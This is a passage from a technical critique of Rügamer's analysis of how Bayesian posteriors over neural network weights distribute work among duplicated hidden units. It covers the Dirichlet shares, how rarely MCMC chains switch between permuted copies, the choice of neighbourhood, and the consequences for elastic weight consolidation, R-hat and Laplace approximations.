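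Rügamer tested the theory on artificial data with five inputs and a true network of five units. The data sets ranged from $2^6=64$ to $2^{14}=16{,}384$ observations, and the fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 units. Each chain started from weights found by ordinary training, ran for 1,000 warm-up steps, and then kept 1,000 draws, one every ten steps.

In the five-unit network, prediction improved with more data while the total variance of the weights across copies stayed constant. Within a single copy, the variance vanished. Some variance from rescaling should have remained, though it would be small if the prior was narrow compared with the true weights. In the wider networks, the distribution of the shares and the averages of the copies' weights and of their squares closely matched the theory for groups of 2 to 14 copies.

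This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The average squared weight of a copy, relative to $\omega^*$, must be $1/k$ for every symmetric way of splitting a unit, so it does not test the Dirichlet distribution. The formula given for estimating the shares also has a problem, because it uses the lengths of the copies' weights without squaring them. For $p=5$ and two copies that follow the theory, the estimated shares would have variance 0.011 instead of 0.036. If the experiment used the formula as written, the match with the predicted curve counts against the theory.

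Chains rarely moved between permuted copies. The expected number of switches per chain was below one for every sample size and width, with both samplers that Rügamer tried. A corollary states that a chain will almost surely stay in one copy, but its proof assumes that each update moves relabelled settings in exactly the same way. Independent random noise on each weight breaks this assumption, and a sampler that converges to the full posterior must eventually visit every copy. The experiments therefore show only that switches are rare in chains of the length tested.

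A second measurement is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. It is the smallest difference, across all units, between a unit's best and second-best match in the previous draw. A small value means that two units are almost interchangeable, so the chain is close to the boundary of a permutation's region. Rügamer instead interprets small values as a sign that the chain is deep inside one region.

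### What the neighbourhood assumes

The split solutions have zero volume in weight space, so defining a posterior on them requires a further assumption. Rügamer surrounds them with a tube of uniform width, conditions the posterior on the weights lying inside it, and lets the width shrink to zero. The likelihood and the prior density are constant along the solutions, so this choice determines the distribution of the shares.

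The factor $r^p$ in the proof corresponds to a neighbourhood in which each copy's direction may vary by the same angle. Such a neighbourhood is wider around longer weight vectors, which makes equal splits more likely. A tube of uniform width does not lead to the stated theorem. With two copies, the relative lengths $(\sqrt{c_1},\sqrt{c_2})$ form a quarter of a circle, and equal pieces of the arc have tubes of equal volume. The position on the arc is therefore uniform, and the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2 for every $p$. Very unequal splits are then the most likely, and the variance of each share is 1/8.

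The actual posterior has no tube of fixed shape. According to singular learning theory, it weights solutions by the nearby volume in which the divergence $K$ is below about $1/n$. Suppose the incoming weights of two copies differ in direction by a small angle $\delta$. The function is then wrong only in a strip of inputs, of width proportional to $\delta$, where one copy is active and the other is not. The error in the strip is of order $c(1-c)\delta$, and integrating its square gives

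$$K\propto c^2(1-c)^2\,|\delta|^3.$$

The angle can therefore be as large as about $n^{-1/3}$ in each of $p-1$ directions, so the volume for splitting is of order $n^{-(p-1)/3}$. If the surplus unit is idle instead, its outgoing weight must be within about $n^{-1/2}$ of zero but its incoming weights are free, so the volume is of order $n^{-1/2}$. With five inputs, the volume for splitting is of order $n^{-4/3}$, and the posterior odds in favour of an idle unit grow like $n^{5/6}$. A hundred times as much data multiplies these odds by about 46. With two inputs, the volume for splitting is of order $n^{-1/3}$, which is larger than $n^{-1/2}$, so the odds would favour splitting.

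| Neighbourhood, for $p=5$ and two units | Distribution of the shares | Variance |
|---|---|---:|
| Equal angle around each copy | Dirichlet with parameter 3 | 1/28 |
| Tube of uniform width | Dirichlet with parameter 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Posterior volume, fixed prior, unlimited data | one unit does all the work | 1/4 |

Kobialka and colleagues are more cautious about the Dirichlet result. They describe it as local and say that it does not determine the shape of the full posterior. The experiments do not determine that shape either, because a chain that starts from a split solution may not run long enough to leave it. Starting some chains with an idle surplus unit would be a direct test.

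This doesn't contradict Rügamer's broader conclusion. Some weights remain uncertain after the data have determined the function, whether the surplus unit shares a contribution with other units or contributes nothing.

### When uncertainty about weights matters

This remaining uncertainty does not harm prediction, because the variance of $f(x,w)$ still tends to zero. Rügamer agrees that working with functions instead of weights largely avoids the problem. In the experiments with a 40-unit network and 2,048 observations, averaging over posterior draws and using ten separately trained networks both gave an error of 0.204.

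Methods that use the weights directly, such as elastic weight consolidation, are still affected. Elastic weight consolidation trains a network on a new task while penalising changes to weights that were important for the old one. It usually uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures each weight's importance separately and so doesn't account for how duplicate units can compensate for one another. Rügamer trained a 20-unit network on two tasks in succession, with five true units in each. The second task used the same hidden features but combined them differently. The standard method overestimated the importance of groups of duplicates by a factor of about seven. Correcting for this lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125, and the corrected method did better at all five penalty strengths.

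Convergence checks have a similar problem. The common statistic $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is large when chains are in different copies, even if they give the same predictions. In a test with 40 fitted units and five true ones, weight uncertainty barely changed as the sample grew from 64 to 16,384 observations, while a measure based on predictions fell below the chosen threshold. Removing the variation due to splitting made $\hat R$ a better indicator of convergence than the standard version. Both tests used small artificial problems, and correcting for duplicates first requires a way to identify them.

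The shape of the solution set also limits Gaussian approximations to the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the best weights. *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation* (2019) shows that when the matrix of second derivatives is singular, the approximation can converge to the posterior only if the set of minimisers is linear. Neither the quarter circle of split solutions nor the curve $ab=1$ that rescaling produces is linear. Researchers are still working on the rescaling problem, as in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026).
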